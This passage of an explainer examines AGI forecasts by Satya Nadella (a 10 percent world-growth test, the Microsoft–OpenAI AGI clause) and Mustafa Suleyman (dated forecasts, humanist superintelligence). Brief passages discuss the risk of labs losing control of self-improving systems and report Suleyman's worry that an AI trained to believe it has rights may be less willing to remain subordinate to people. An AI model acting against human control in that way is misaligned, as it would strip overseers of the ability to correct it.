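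Meta's reorganisation is good evidence that it was losing to its rivals and much weaker evidence that superintelligence was close. Zuckerberg's decision does lend the second claim some support, because he knew LeCun's arguments, saw results that outsiders did not, and still paid heavily to bring in Wang. But according to SuanNi, Wang says he came because Llama 4 showed that Meta had fallen behind. Meta also needed a competitive LLM whether or not LLMs lead to human-level AI.

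It also makes agreement inside Meta less informative than it used to be. Researchers who doubt that scaling will work have good reasons to leave a lab devoted to scaling, and the lab has little reason to hire more of them. If everyone there now expects superintelligence soon, that may be because the skeptics have left.

It is safer to track the forecasts of individuals than those of companies. LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end was inconvenient for Meta when he worked there. At AMI Labs it helps him raise money, because investors have more reason to fund world models if he is right. He gave nearly the same forecast in both jobs, so he probably believes it.

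## How does Satya Nadella say we will know that AGI has arrived?

Satya Nadella has never given a date for AGI. He thinks the sign to watch for is economic growth of about 10 percent a year, and that an AI company's announcement that it has reached AGI means very little. Musk, Zuckerberg and LeCun predict what machines will be able to do, while Nadella's test depends on what everyone else manages to do with them, so it takes longer to pass and is harder to fake.

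### The growth test

Nadella said in February 2025 that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. He was answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had pointed out that Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, would reach $130 billion in about four years if the trend continued, and asked what all that intelligence would be used for. According to the transcript, Patel's *Satya Nadella* (2025), Nadella said that if AI was going to be like the Industrial Revolution, he wanted "that Industrial Revolution type of growth". He dismissed "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

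Nadella was less clear about how much growth would count. He said "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%", and then that the real benchmark was the world growing at 10 percent. He probably meant 10 percent for the world and 7 percent for rich countries, which would be 5 percent after inflation. This fits what he had just said, that rich countries were growing at about 2 percent, or zero after inflation. But 2 percent is roughly their growth rate after inflation, so reaching 5 percent would be a smaller jump than he thought.

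The comparison with the Industrial Revolution doesn't quite work either. Economic historians estimate that Britain grew by only 1 to 2 percent a year between 1760 and 1830, which today's rich countries already match. The Industrial Revolution was remarkable because growth then continued for two centuries. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* repeats both mistakes. World growth of 10 percent a year would have no precedent, since even the boom from 1950 to 1973 averaged about 5 percent.

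An economy growing at a rate $g$ doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. The table applies this formula to a world economy of $100 trillion, the round figure Patel used.

| Annual growth | Where it applies | Time to double | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Rich countries, roughly, today | 35 years | $122 trillion |
| 3% | The world, roughly, today | 23 years | $134 trillion |
| 5% | Nadella's marker for rich countries, after inflation | 14 years | $163 trillion |
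| 7% | The same marker, before inflation | 10 years | $197 trillion |
| 10% | Nadella's marker for the world | 7 years | $259 trillion |

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1 percent in 2026 and that advanced economies would grow 1.6 percent. Because the world's workforce grows by about 1 percent a year, 10 percent growth would require output per worker to rise by about 9 percent a year. In the United States, output per hour has risen by an average of about 2 percent a year since the late 1940s.

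Patel thought that 10 percent growth would probably require something like AGI, because the value involved was close to the world's total wages, which he put at about $60 trillion. In the table, a world growing at 10 percent produces $125 trillion more a year after ten years than one growing at 3 percent, about twice that wage total. This supports his view, because it is hard to see where so much extra output could come from unless machines were doing most kinds of work.

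### Does AI investment need 10 percent growth to pay off?

Nadella's test also reflects how he thinks about investment. He told Patel that the big winners from AI would be the industries that use it, not technology companies, and that once those industries became more productive, "we'll be fine as an industry." Companies that build data centres need customers who gain more from AI than they pay for it.

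Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years, and its investors want a 10 percent return. In billions of dollars, the data centres must bring in

$$\frac{100 \times 0.1}{1 - 1.1^{-5}} \approx 26$$

a year, or perhaps $40 billion once the company has paid for electricity, staff and other running costs. If customers pay a quarter of what they gain from AI, they have to gain $160 billion a year. Most of the benefit must therefore appear outside the technology industry, as Nadella says.

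But $160 billion is only 0.16 percent of a $100 trillion economy. The world's hyperscalers were expected to spend about $500 billion in 2026, and on the same assumptions their customers would have to gain $800 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of world output. If the companies kept spending at that rate, world growth of a little under 4 percent would be enough to justify it. AI could therefore be a very good investment for years without growth coming anywhere near the 10 percent in Nadella's test, which he needs for his comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

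Patel made nearly the opposite objection, that $80 billion of investment looked small if Nadella really thought 10 percent growth was possible, and that Microsoft should perhaps be spending $800 billion. Nadella agreed with the logic but said that supply and demand had to match at some point. Before investing more, he wanted evidence that Microsoft could turn "yesterday's, let's call it capital, into today's demand". Zuckerberg faced the same uncertainty and decided to build early.

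Nadella also expected other companies to build too much computing capacity, and said he was "thrilled" to be leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028, when prices would have fallen. There was little sign of falling prices by July 2026, when Zuckerberg said companies were offering Meta well above cost for its computing power. Meanwhile, Microsoft had built a lot of capacity itself. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, values its property and equipment at $313 billion in June 2026, up from $205 billion a year earlier. Depreciation, the yearly cost of assets wearing out or going out of date, rose from $22 billion to $34 billion. Microsoft has to recover that money from customers whether or not anyone builds AGI.

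### AGI without growth

AGI could exist for years before it had much effect on growth, and Nadella gave Patel several reasons why. Before personal computers, he said, a multinational company made its forecasts by sending faxes and memos, and the result might arrive just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email sped this up only because people changed how they did the job. He expects AI to require similar changes in sales, finance and supply chains, and compared them to lean manufacturing, in which factories gradually found and removed waste.

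The law could slow growth further. Nadella said that nobody can deploy very capable AI today unless a person accepts liability for it, and that "no society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'" A model could diagnose patients as well as any doctor and still add little to output until lawmakers decided who pays for its mistakes. Patel replied that some countries might have more permissive laws. Growth might then appear there first, which would help show how much the law was holding it back elsewhere.

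Tasks that only people can do would also limit growth. Suppose AI makes a share $f$ of all work almost free, the economy needs the remaining work in fixed proportion to it, and everyone whose job AI takes over moves to the remaining work. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

If AI took over half of all work, output would double. If this happened over ten years, on top of the usual 3 percent growth, the world economy would grow at 10.4 percent a year and just pass Nadella's test. Over twenty years, it would grow at 6.6 percent a year and fail. To pass over twenty years, AI would have to take over 73 percent of all work. This crude model leaves out AI speeding up scientific research, which could make growth much faster, and people being unable to find new work, which would make it slower.

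Nadella doubts that AI will ever take over all cognitive work, because people will keep finding more to do. For example, an AI agent might sort his email and leave him three drafts to review. When Patel asked whether AI would eventually review the drafts too, Nadella said it might, but "there will be a third thing." Patel compared people to horses, which are still useful on some terrain but no longer have millions of jobs. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of cognitive labour for only about 200 years and could learn to value other things.

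His answer shows that people may always have something worthwhile to do, but not that anyone will pay them to do it. New tasks have created jobs in the past partly because people could learn them faster than machines could. People would lose that advantage to an AI that could learn any new task within a day. We can apply the growth test without settling this argument, because output can be measured whether or not the list of human tasks keeps growing.

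### Growth without AGI

Growth can also reach 10 percent without AGI. China's economy grew at about that rate for three decades after 1980, mostly because people left farms for more productive work and companies adopted technology that existed elsewhere. Ireland's GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved intellectual property there. But the world as a whole can't copy technology from somewhere richer or attract assets from abroad, so these cases are a problem only if the test is applied to single countries.

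The 5 percent marker for rich countries is much easier to pass for reasons unrelated to AGI. As a group, they passed it in 2021 by recovering from the pandemic. World growth that year was only about 6 percent, even with the rebound from the previous year's fall in output. A sensible version of Nadella's test would therefore use the world figure and require several years of fast growth.

The AI building boom is another possible source of error. Statisticians count $500 billion of data centres as output in the year companies build them, even if the buildings later stand empty. That is about half a percent of the world economy, which is too little to produce 10 percent growth, but people could mistake a modest rise for a benefit of AI when it only reflected spending on construction. Nadella seemed to have this in mind when he said growth "can't just be supply-side."

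If the world economy grew at 10 percent a year for several years, that would be strong evidence that something like AGI existed. Growth of 3 percent is much weaker evidence that AGI doesn't exist, because AI may be capable but expensive, illegal to use for some jobs, or still new.

### What date does the test imply?

Nadella has come closest to giving a date when talking about how technology spreads. In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for a second time, with Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the transcript, *Satya Nadella*, he said that the Industrial Revolution brought economic growth only after about 70 years of diffusion. What took 70 years then, or maybe 150, might take 20 or 25 this time. He said he would love that, "if we're lucky."

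Nadella didn't say which year he was counting from. The growth would come between 2042 and 2047 if he meant the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, or between 2045 and 2050 if he meant the interview. This is a hope rather than a forecast, but it shows that his test could be met long after the dates other leaders give, even if they are right about the technology.

He also seems to expect the technology to take some time. He told the two Patels that superintelligence required perhaps five to eight more breakthroughs, and that Microsoft's own research would prepare the company for them. Demis Hassabis thought AGI might need only one or two, though superintelligence is a higher target. Nadella didn't estimate how long a breakthrough takes.

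Dwarkesh Patel also suggested that Nadella expected slow progress in the short term but thought believers in AGI would be right in the end. Patel asked what a hyperscaler should do if it thought that what OpenAI's Sam Altman expected in three years wouldn't happen until 2040. Nadella didn't dispute Patel's description of his views, but 2040 was Patel's example, not Nadella's forecast.

Nadella said Microsoft should treat computing power for research as a research expense and increase it perhaps tenfold every 16 months to two years. "The rest is all demand driven," he said. He was willing to build a little ahead of demand, but not so far ahead that Microsoft couldn't sell what it had built. He also didn't want to buy too many chips of one generation and then spend four or five years paying for them while better ones came out.

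This plan doesn't require Microsoft to know when AGI will arrive. If AGI comes early, the research budget should keep the company involved, and if it comes late, most of the data centres will still have paying customers. The plan would do badly if AGI came so suddenly that whoever had the most computing power at that moment won everything.

### A model that learns every job

Dwarkesh Patel pressed Nadella on a version of that possibility. Patel said that human workers become valuable partly by learning on the job, and that human-level AI would have to do the same, an ability known as continual learning. Copies of one model could then work throughout the economy and combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The company with the leading model would get further ahead with every job its model learned. If another company had that model, being able to switch suppliers wouldn't help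 Microsoft much.

Nadella agreed that if one model saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop", but he didn't expect that to happen. Programmers already used several competing models, he said, much as companies use different databases for different purposes. A model might gain an advantage by learning from its users, but not in every field, country and type of business at once. Governments and large companies also dislike depending on one supplier, and he thought there would always be an open-source alternative.

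The comparison with today's market is weak evidence. Today's models learn very little from their work after training, so they couldn't have shown the effect Patel was worried about even if he was right. Nadella's point about customers is better, because a model can combine what it learns at two banks only if both allow it, and each has a good reason not to help its rival.

By June 2026, Nadella was warning companies about something similar. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'* (Moore, 2026) reports that he compared the spread of AI to the early years of globalisation and cautioned against giving AI models too much control and information. This suggests he took Patel's scenario more seriously than his November answer had implied.

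Continual learning would also undermine his estimate of 20 to 25 years. He expects AI to spread slowly because every company has to redesign its work around it. A model that learned on the job could fit into the existing work, as a new employee does, and then help redesign it. Liability and chip shortages would still slow the spread of AI, but growth might follow within a few years of AGI instead of a few decades.

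### "AGI-pilled" about the economy

In November 2026 Nadella told The Verge that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes him as meaning it "at an economy level", and The Verge explained that he was talking about how AI might change the structure of the economy and politics. He had judged AI by its economic effects since at least February 2025, but he was now willing to say those effects might be larger.

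Nadella returned to practical questions in an essay a few weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, reports that he advises companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they choose a model, and that he thinks AI is already capable enough for much office work. Das (2026), in *Microsoft's Nadella Questions AI Race*, introduces his position with the line "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it."

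If AI is already good enough for much office work and the world economy is still growing at about 3 percent, a lack of intelligence may not be what is holding growth back. This fits what Nadella said about slow adoption in 2025. It also shows a weakness of the growth test, because growth would look much the same whether models were still too weak to be useful or were very capable but most companies hadn't worked out how to use them. Distinguishing between these cases would require testing the models directly, as the benchmarks he dislikes are meant to do.

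### Why AGI had a price at Microsoft

While Nadella was calling AGI announcements nonsensical, Microsoft had a contract with OpenAI under which such an announcement could cost it a great deal of money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the relevant terms from 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. OpenAI said then that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

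OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't explain how to measure this. In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a more concrete definition. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

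The reported contract's profit-based definition was easier to check than the charter's, but Hendrycks and colleagues criticised it by pointing to the iPhone's profits. It also set a much lower threshold than Nadella's. World growth of 10 percent would add $10 trillion of output in the first year, 100 times the profits in the contract, though output and profit aren't the same thing.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by then, so it had good reason to want a strict definition. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because declaring AGI could free it from its obligations or at least give it bargaining power.

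The companies revised the contract in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) said that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. But it would still lose other benefits once AGI arrived, including its share of OpenAI's revenue and the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud, Azure. The revenue share was 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

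The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that neither company had defined AGI, named the panel's experts or published the criteria they would use. It also called it odd that leaders who had dismissed the term in public were basing such large deals on it. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature announcement, but it could only check a declaration OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI never declared AGI, a system could be AGI in the ordinary sense and not count as AGI under the contract.

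The revision also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. Earlier terms had prevented this and capped the size of its training runs. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

$$6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Under a cap on computation, a company that wants a model with twice as many parameters has to train it on half as much data. It can choose the best balance between the two, but eventually it falls behind competitors that can increase both.

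Some limits remained after October 2025. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, computing thresholds would apply to the resulting models. Microsoft said these thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably had little effect at first. Nadella told the two Patels that the new agreement let Microsoft be "very, very clear" about building a world-class superintelligence team, which Suleyman would lead.

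### What still depends on AGI?

OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI in their contract, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. Two months later they removed most of the consequences of deciding that it had. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm that follows the company, both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

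| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Azure's exclusive right to OpenAI's models for developers | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can use any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
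| Limits on Microsoft's training with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The phrase is clear about the payments but less clear about the last two rows. If the October terms still apply to those rows, a verified declaration of AGI could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods a few years early, and a declaration would also lift the limits on training. Both could matter to Microsoft's researchers, but they are worth much less than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

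A strict definition of AGI therefore protected a lot of Microsoft's money in February 2025 but very little after April 2026. Nadella was still judging AI by its effect on the economy in December 2026, so the contract can't have been his only reason for doing so.

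## What has Mustafa Suleyman forecast, and how have his terms changed?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gives the dates that Nadella avoids. His forecasts seem to conflict, mostly because they are about different targets. In December 2024 he thought AGI might take up to ten years. In February 2026 he expected AI to automate most office tasks within 18 months, and in June he called superintelligence "just around the corner". But he has also changed his date for a single target. He has forecast AI that can do most knowledge work three times, and the second date was several years earlier than the first, while the third was slightly later than the second.

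| Said | Target | Date named | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | Mid-2025 at the earliest | 2 years or more |
| January 2024 | AI creates and runs a business | By January 2029 | Within 5 years |
| December 2024 | AGI, including physical labour | Late 2029 to late 2031, perhaps as late as 2034 | 5 to 7 years, up to 10 |
| December 2024 | AI can do most knowledge work | Late 2029 to late 2034 | 5 to 10 years |
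| December 2025 | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | By late 2027 | Within 2 years |
| February 2026 | AI fully automates most professional tasks at a computer | February to August 2027 | 12 to 18 months |
| June 2026 | Superintelligence | None | "Just around the corner" |
| June 2026 | The singularity, when a superintelligence improves itself without limit | None | Decades |
| December 2026 | AI exceeds people on many, if not most, digital knowledge tasks | 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Up to 25 months |

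### The modern Turing test

In 2023 Suleyman was running a chatbot startup, Inflection AI, and wanted a milestone between chatbots and AGI. In his book *The Coming Wave* he called it artificial capable intelligence (ACI), meaning AI that can carry out complex real-world goals with little oversight. A machine passes the original Turing test by convincing people in a typed conversation that it is human. According to Fortune (2023), Suleyman thought passing did not show what a system could do or whether it could plan.

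In July 2023, Suleyman proposed a replacement for the Turing test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). Analytics India Magazine quotes the instruction to the AI: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The AI would have to find out what was selling, design a product, find a manufacturer and agree a contract, then write the listing, run the marketing and improve the product as buyers responded. A person could still open the bank account and sign the papers. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, quotes him as wanting to know whether a machine, intelligent or not, can make "a meaningful impact in the world".

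In the article he thought a pass might be as little as two years away, in mid-2025. In the book he was more cautious, expecting an AI to pass with a few human interventions within a year and on its own in three to five years, between 2026 and 2028. At Davos in January 2024 he predicted that AI would create and run its own business within five years, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. In December 2025 he told the podcast Moonshots (2025) that agents would pass within two years. His most optimistic date proved too early, but the dates in his main forecast have stayed roughly the same for more than two years, which is unusual among the speakers here.

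In January 2026 he called ACI the next big milestone on the way to AGI and asked whether an agent could "legally" make the money, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026). The added word rules out fraud but not luck. An agent that staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet that paid out $1 million would win one time in ten, so a single pass would be weak evidence of skill. Three passes in three attempts would happen by luck only once in a thousand.

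The test is also odd as a step before AGI, because very few people could pass it. It would get harder as more agents became able to pass it, since they would all be looking for the same gaps in the market.

The closest attempts at Suleyman's test come from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and tools such as email and internet search, and its score is the money it holds after 365 simulated days. A chart from AI Engineer (2026), a developers' conference, shows Western models' balances rising by about $800 for each month of later release, but it leaves out the models that lost money. The best models have passed $5,000, the tenfold return Suleyman asked for, but they started with one two-hundredth of the capital and had a simulated year instead of a few months. A vending machine also has a limited number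 of customers, which limits how much any agent can earn.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs also tested agents in real businesses, first installing a vending machine for an agent to run without human input, then moving on to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. These businesses are better evidence of ACI than the simulation, since real suppliers and customers do unexpected things. But a well-run cafe doesn't multiply its capital by ten in a few months, so an agent could be capable in Suleyman's sense and still fail his test.

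### Two to five generations of chips

Suleyman's longest forecast came in December 2024, nine months after he joined Microsoft. Nilay Patel, in *Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, asked him whether AGI was possible on current hardware. Suleyman didn't think Nvidia's GB200 chips could do it, but found it plausible "in the next two to five generations". He said each generation took 18 to 24 months, which gives

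$$2 \times 18 = 36 \text{ months} \quad\text{to}\quad 5 \times 24 = 120 \text{ months},$$

or late 2027 to late 2034. Within that range he favoured five to seven years, so late 2029 to late 2031. When Patel summed this up as two to ten years, Suleyman answered that the uncertainty was too high for categorical statements.

Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* quotes Suleyman as saying "I think it's a high probability that it's two years away". In the transcript, those words follow "I don't want to say", so the quotation reverses his meaning.

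The estimate has the same gap as Musk's argument from hardware. Suleyman said how long a generation takes but didn't explain why AGI should need two to five more instead of ten. His figure for the length of a generation is also doubtful, because Nvidia had announced earlier in 2024 that it would release a new design every year. If each design counts as a generation, his range shrinks to between late 2026 and late 2029.

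Much of Suleyman's caution came from his definition of AGI. He said it had to perform well "across all human-level training environments", including physical labour, and robotics was progressing slowly. He gave a separate forecast for knowledge work alone, saying that AI could likely do most of it in five to ten years but that such a system would not necessarily be AGI.

### Superintelligence with limits

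In the same interview Suleyman said he shied away from the language of superintelligence and cared more about making AI useful than about "the theoretical super intelligence quest". Eleven months later he was leading Microsoft's superintelligence team. In the meantime, Microsoft had renegotiated the contract that had kept it from pursuing AGI on its own. His earlier lack of interest may have been sincere, but Microsoft was not free to have him lead such a team at the time.

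In the November 2025 essay that launched the team, Suleyman mentions a new cluster of GB200s, the chips he had said could not produce AGI. The two statements may be consistent, since a lab can start on one generation of chips and finish on another, but they suggest that he expected the project to take many years.

Suleyman calls the team's aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems without high autonomy or open-ended self-improvement. They stay subordinate to people and tend to work in one field at a time, but within that field they can be far better than any person. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that coordinates several AI models to diagnose patients. It got 85 percent of difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, against about 20 percent for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so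 the gap would be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

That month he called unlimited superintelligence an "anti-goal" on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, in an interview that The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025) transcribes. His reason is that nobody knows how to control a system that keeps getting smarter. According to the essay, people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and every lab and government would have to succeed.

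Suppose one lab has a 1 percent chance each year of losing control of such a system. Its chance of never losing control over 50 years is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 percent. If ten labs run the same risk independently, the chance that none of them loses control in that time is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1 percent. The 1 percent annual risk is made up, but with any fixed annual risk above zero, the chance of never losing control falls toward zero over time.

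The same arithmetic is a problem for his solution because Microsoft's restraint removes only one lab from the calculation. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and says companies and governments will have to coordinate.

It is also unclear how far Microsoft has kept to the plan. Its first flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, came out in June 2026, and Suleyman described it as "general-purpose". He wants customers to train it further for their own fields, so perhaps the specialisation comes later. But that means Microsoft builds a general system first and customers decide what to do with it. The modern Turing test also fits the plan badly. In January 2026, two months after promising "real restrictions on autonomy", Suleyman was looking forward to an agent that could run a business almost alone.

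### What he told the Financial Times

Suleyman made his best-known forecast in an interview that the *Financial Times* posted on 12 February 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then discussed white-collar work at a computer, such as that of a lawyer, accountant, project manager or marketing person. "Most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI," he said, "within the next 12 to 18 months."

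The window therefore runs from February to August 2027. It had not opened by early December 2026, and nobody can score the forecast yet.

The two halves of the claim also need different evidence. Human-level performance means AI can do a task as well as a professional, while "fully automated" means it does the whole task without anyone stepping in. A model might draft a contract as well as a good lawyer while firms kept paying lawyers to read every draft. Suleyman gave both halves roughly the same date, which leaves no time for companies to adopt the technology, although Nadella expects adoption to take decades.

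Suleyman also had a commercial interest in the forecast. TechSpot reports that he talked in the interview about "professional-grade AGI", able to do almost everything a human professional does, and that Microsoft expected it to win a large share of the business market. Executives might well be more willing to buy AI for their offices after hearing that the work will be automated next year.

Critics took the forecast to be about jobs. In May, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published a commentary that described Suleyman as giving workers 12 to 18 months before AI completely absorbed their jobs. It compared the renewed press coverage to tabloid stories about giant sharks. Fortune (2026) had also read his timeline as bad news for law and business graduates.

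### Tasks or jobs?

In June, in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Nilay Patel read the quotation back to Suleyman and asked whether he stood by it. Suleyman replied, "I said tasks. So that does not mean jobs." He said the distinction was perhaps "too nuanced even for the Financial Times". In his account, sending an email or putting together a presentation is a task, while a job is a set of tasks plus the judgment that holds them together.

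He was right about what he had said but unfair to the newspaper, whose own post on X had said "most of the tasks". Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, treats the June answer as a reversal. Suleyman had never said that AI would replace lawyers, so he didn't reverse himself on jobs, but he did narrow his claim about tasks. In February he was talking about most, if not all, professional tasks, and in June about the "narrow administrative menial" ones, leaving people the creative work and the judgment. He also didn't repeat the 12 to 18 months, and said people could quibble over whether it would take a few years, a decade or 20 years.

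Even with that distinction, many jobs could still be lost. If AI took over 60 percent of lawyers' hours, clients would have to want two and a half times as much legal work to keep every lawyer employed. That could happen, because many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, but it is much less likely within 18 months. Suleyman never said whether he was counting tasks or hours, and "most tasks" might be a small part of the hours. A lawyer may do twenty kinds of task, and the fifteen easiest might take up only a third of the week.

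### The evidence so far

Coding is the best evidence for Suleyman's forecast. He said in June that AI had come to match people on many coding tasks in the previous six months, and the autumn's mathematical results show that it can also do much harder work with little help. Patel objected that a legal brief can't be checked by computer the way code can, and that a judge can punish a lawyer for getting it wrong. Suleyman answered that good code also has to be useful and easy to change, which automatic tests can't determine. He added that chatbots had become enormously better at conversation, which can't be checked automatically either, by learning from how people used them.

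This is a fair reply for tasks where users can soon tell a good result from a bad one, such as choosing a restaurant for the evening. But someone who asks for tax advice may not learn for three years whether it was good, and until then will reward the answer that sounded best. Law and accounting, two of his four examples, include a lot of work that users can't judge quickly.

Suleyman measured human-level performance by his own morning briefing. He said AI now summarised his messages and documents, and suggested what to do next, better than his chief of staff could. This is a real task, but a missed email does limited harm, and Suleyman sells the product he was judging.

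He was more modest about agents that act. Two months before the *Financial Times* interview, Bloomberg (2025) asked him whether Copilot Actions, a Microsoft feature that uses a web browser for the user, had managed to book tickets or buy a gift. "It can do it. It doesn't always get it right," he said. Automating most of an accountant's work by August 2027 would require much more than reliably buying a gift.

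Companies that had adopted AI heavily were also seeing uneven gains. Patel pointed out in June that Amazon had taken down a leaderboard of AI use because employees were using AI needlessly to climb it, and that Uber seemed to have spent its yearly AI budget early without seeing the value. Suleyman described these as mistakes along the way and said people told him every day that AI had transformed their work.

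The evidence on jobs was already mixed before he spoke. In August 2025, Stanford economists using payroll records found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI were taking over the simple tasks companies give beginners. But higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology could explain part of the decline, which falls far short of an end to office work.

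### The second half of 2026

Suleyman is still chief executive of Microsoft AI, but he now concentrates on training models. When he joined, he ran consumer products such as Bing and the Copilot app. In September he published an essay accusing Anthropic of teaching Claude to believe that it is conscious and has rights, which he thinks could make AI impossible to control (Yildirim, 2026, *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society*). A day later Nilay Patel interviewed him about whether the industry should slow down (*Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*). His objection to Anthropic's training follows from the humanist essay, because an AI that believes it has its own interests may be less willing to remain subordinate to people.

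On 7 December he gave his newest forecast, for 2027 or 2028 at the latest. Lichtenberg calls it "slightly roomier" than February's. In the 10 months between the two forecasts, the end of the window moved back 16 months, from August 2027 to December 2028. The change from "most, if not all" to "many, if not most" makes the forecast easier to meet, while the change from "human-level" to "exceed" makes it harder. The biggest change is that he no longer mentions full automation, so a model could meet the December forecast in a laboratory.

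He still bases his forecast on computing power. He said training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". In June he had said that computing power had grown a trillionfold over 15 years, or about 6.3-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take three years and nine months, until about September 2030. The increase by the end of 2028 would be only about 45-fold.

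Suleyman also described progress as "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount to a model's scores. A 45-fold increase is worth a little over one and a half such steps. His forecast for 2028 therefore implies that today's models are less than two steps from outdoing people at most digital work. That may well be true, given how good they already are, but the thousandfold runs would come too late to be the reason.

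### Do the forecasts conflict?

Suleyman's forecasts for AGI and for office work are compatible. His December 2024 definition of AGI included physical labour, and a robot that can fix a boiler may well come years after software that can do the accounts. He also kept the singularity separate throughout, so his June 2026 forecast that it is decades away doesn't undermine his forecasts for nearer targets.

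On knowledge work, by contrast, he forecast nearly the same thing both times. In December 2024 his earliest date was late 2029, and in February 2026 it was February 2027, nearly three years sooner. He also made a stronger claim the second time, that AI would fully automate tasks, not just that it could likely do the work. He had good technical reasons to bring the date forward, because coding agents had improved very quickly in the meantime. But by then he also had a lab to staff and a product to sell, and nothing he has said lets an outsider tell how much each influenced the forecast.

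His definitions moved at the same time:

| Said | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Performs well in all human-level environments, including physical labour | A term he avoided |
| November 2025 | Matches people at all tasks | Goes far beyond that |
| December 2025 | Not defined | Better than all humans combined |
| June 2026 | As good as most people at most things | Dramatically better at many tasks, and discovers new knowledge by itself |

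The change from "all" to "most" matters a great deal because the last few tasks are likely to be the hardest. An AI that can't do manual work could now qualify if most of the tasks counted are desk work. Suleyman has given no date for AGI since he loosened the definition, so the 2024 range shouldn't be applied to the new definition.

Suleyman's definition of superintelligence has also become easier to meet. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 arguably satisfy the part about discovering knowledge. But he still requires AI to match people on all tasks first, and leading models don't yet do that. They still miscount coffee mugs, for example.

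Even so, it is hard to say when he expects superintelligence. Early in the June interview, he said it was "just around the corner" while explaining why Microsoft could not depend on OpenAI for the most valuable technology of all time and had to pay for its own. Near the end, he said that human-level performance on most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence". He supported this by saying that a couple more big breakthroughs were probably necessary and that it was an open question whether language models would be enough.

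## What has DeepSeek's founder said about when AGI will come?

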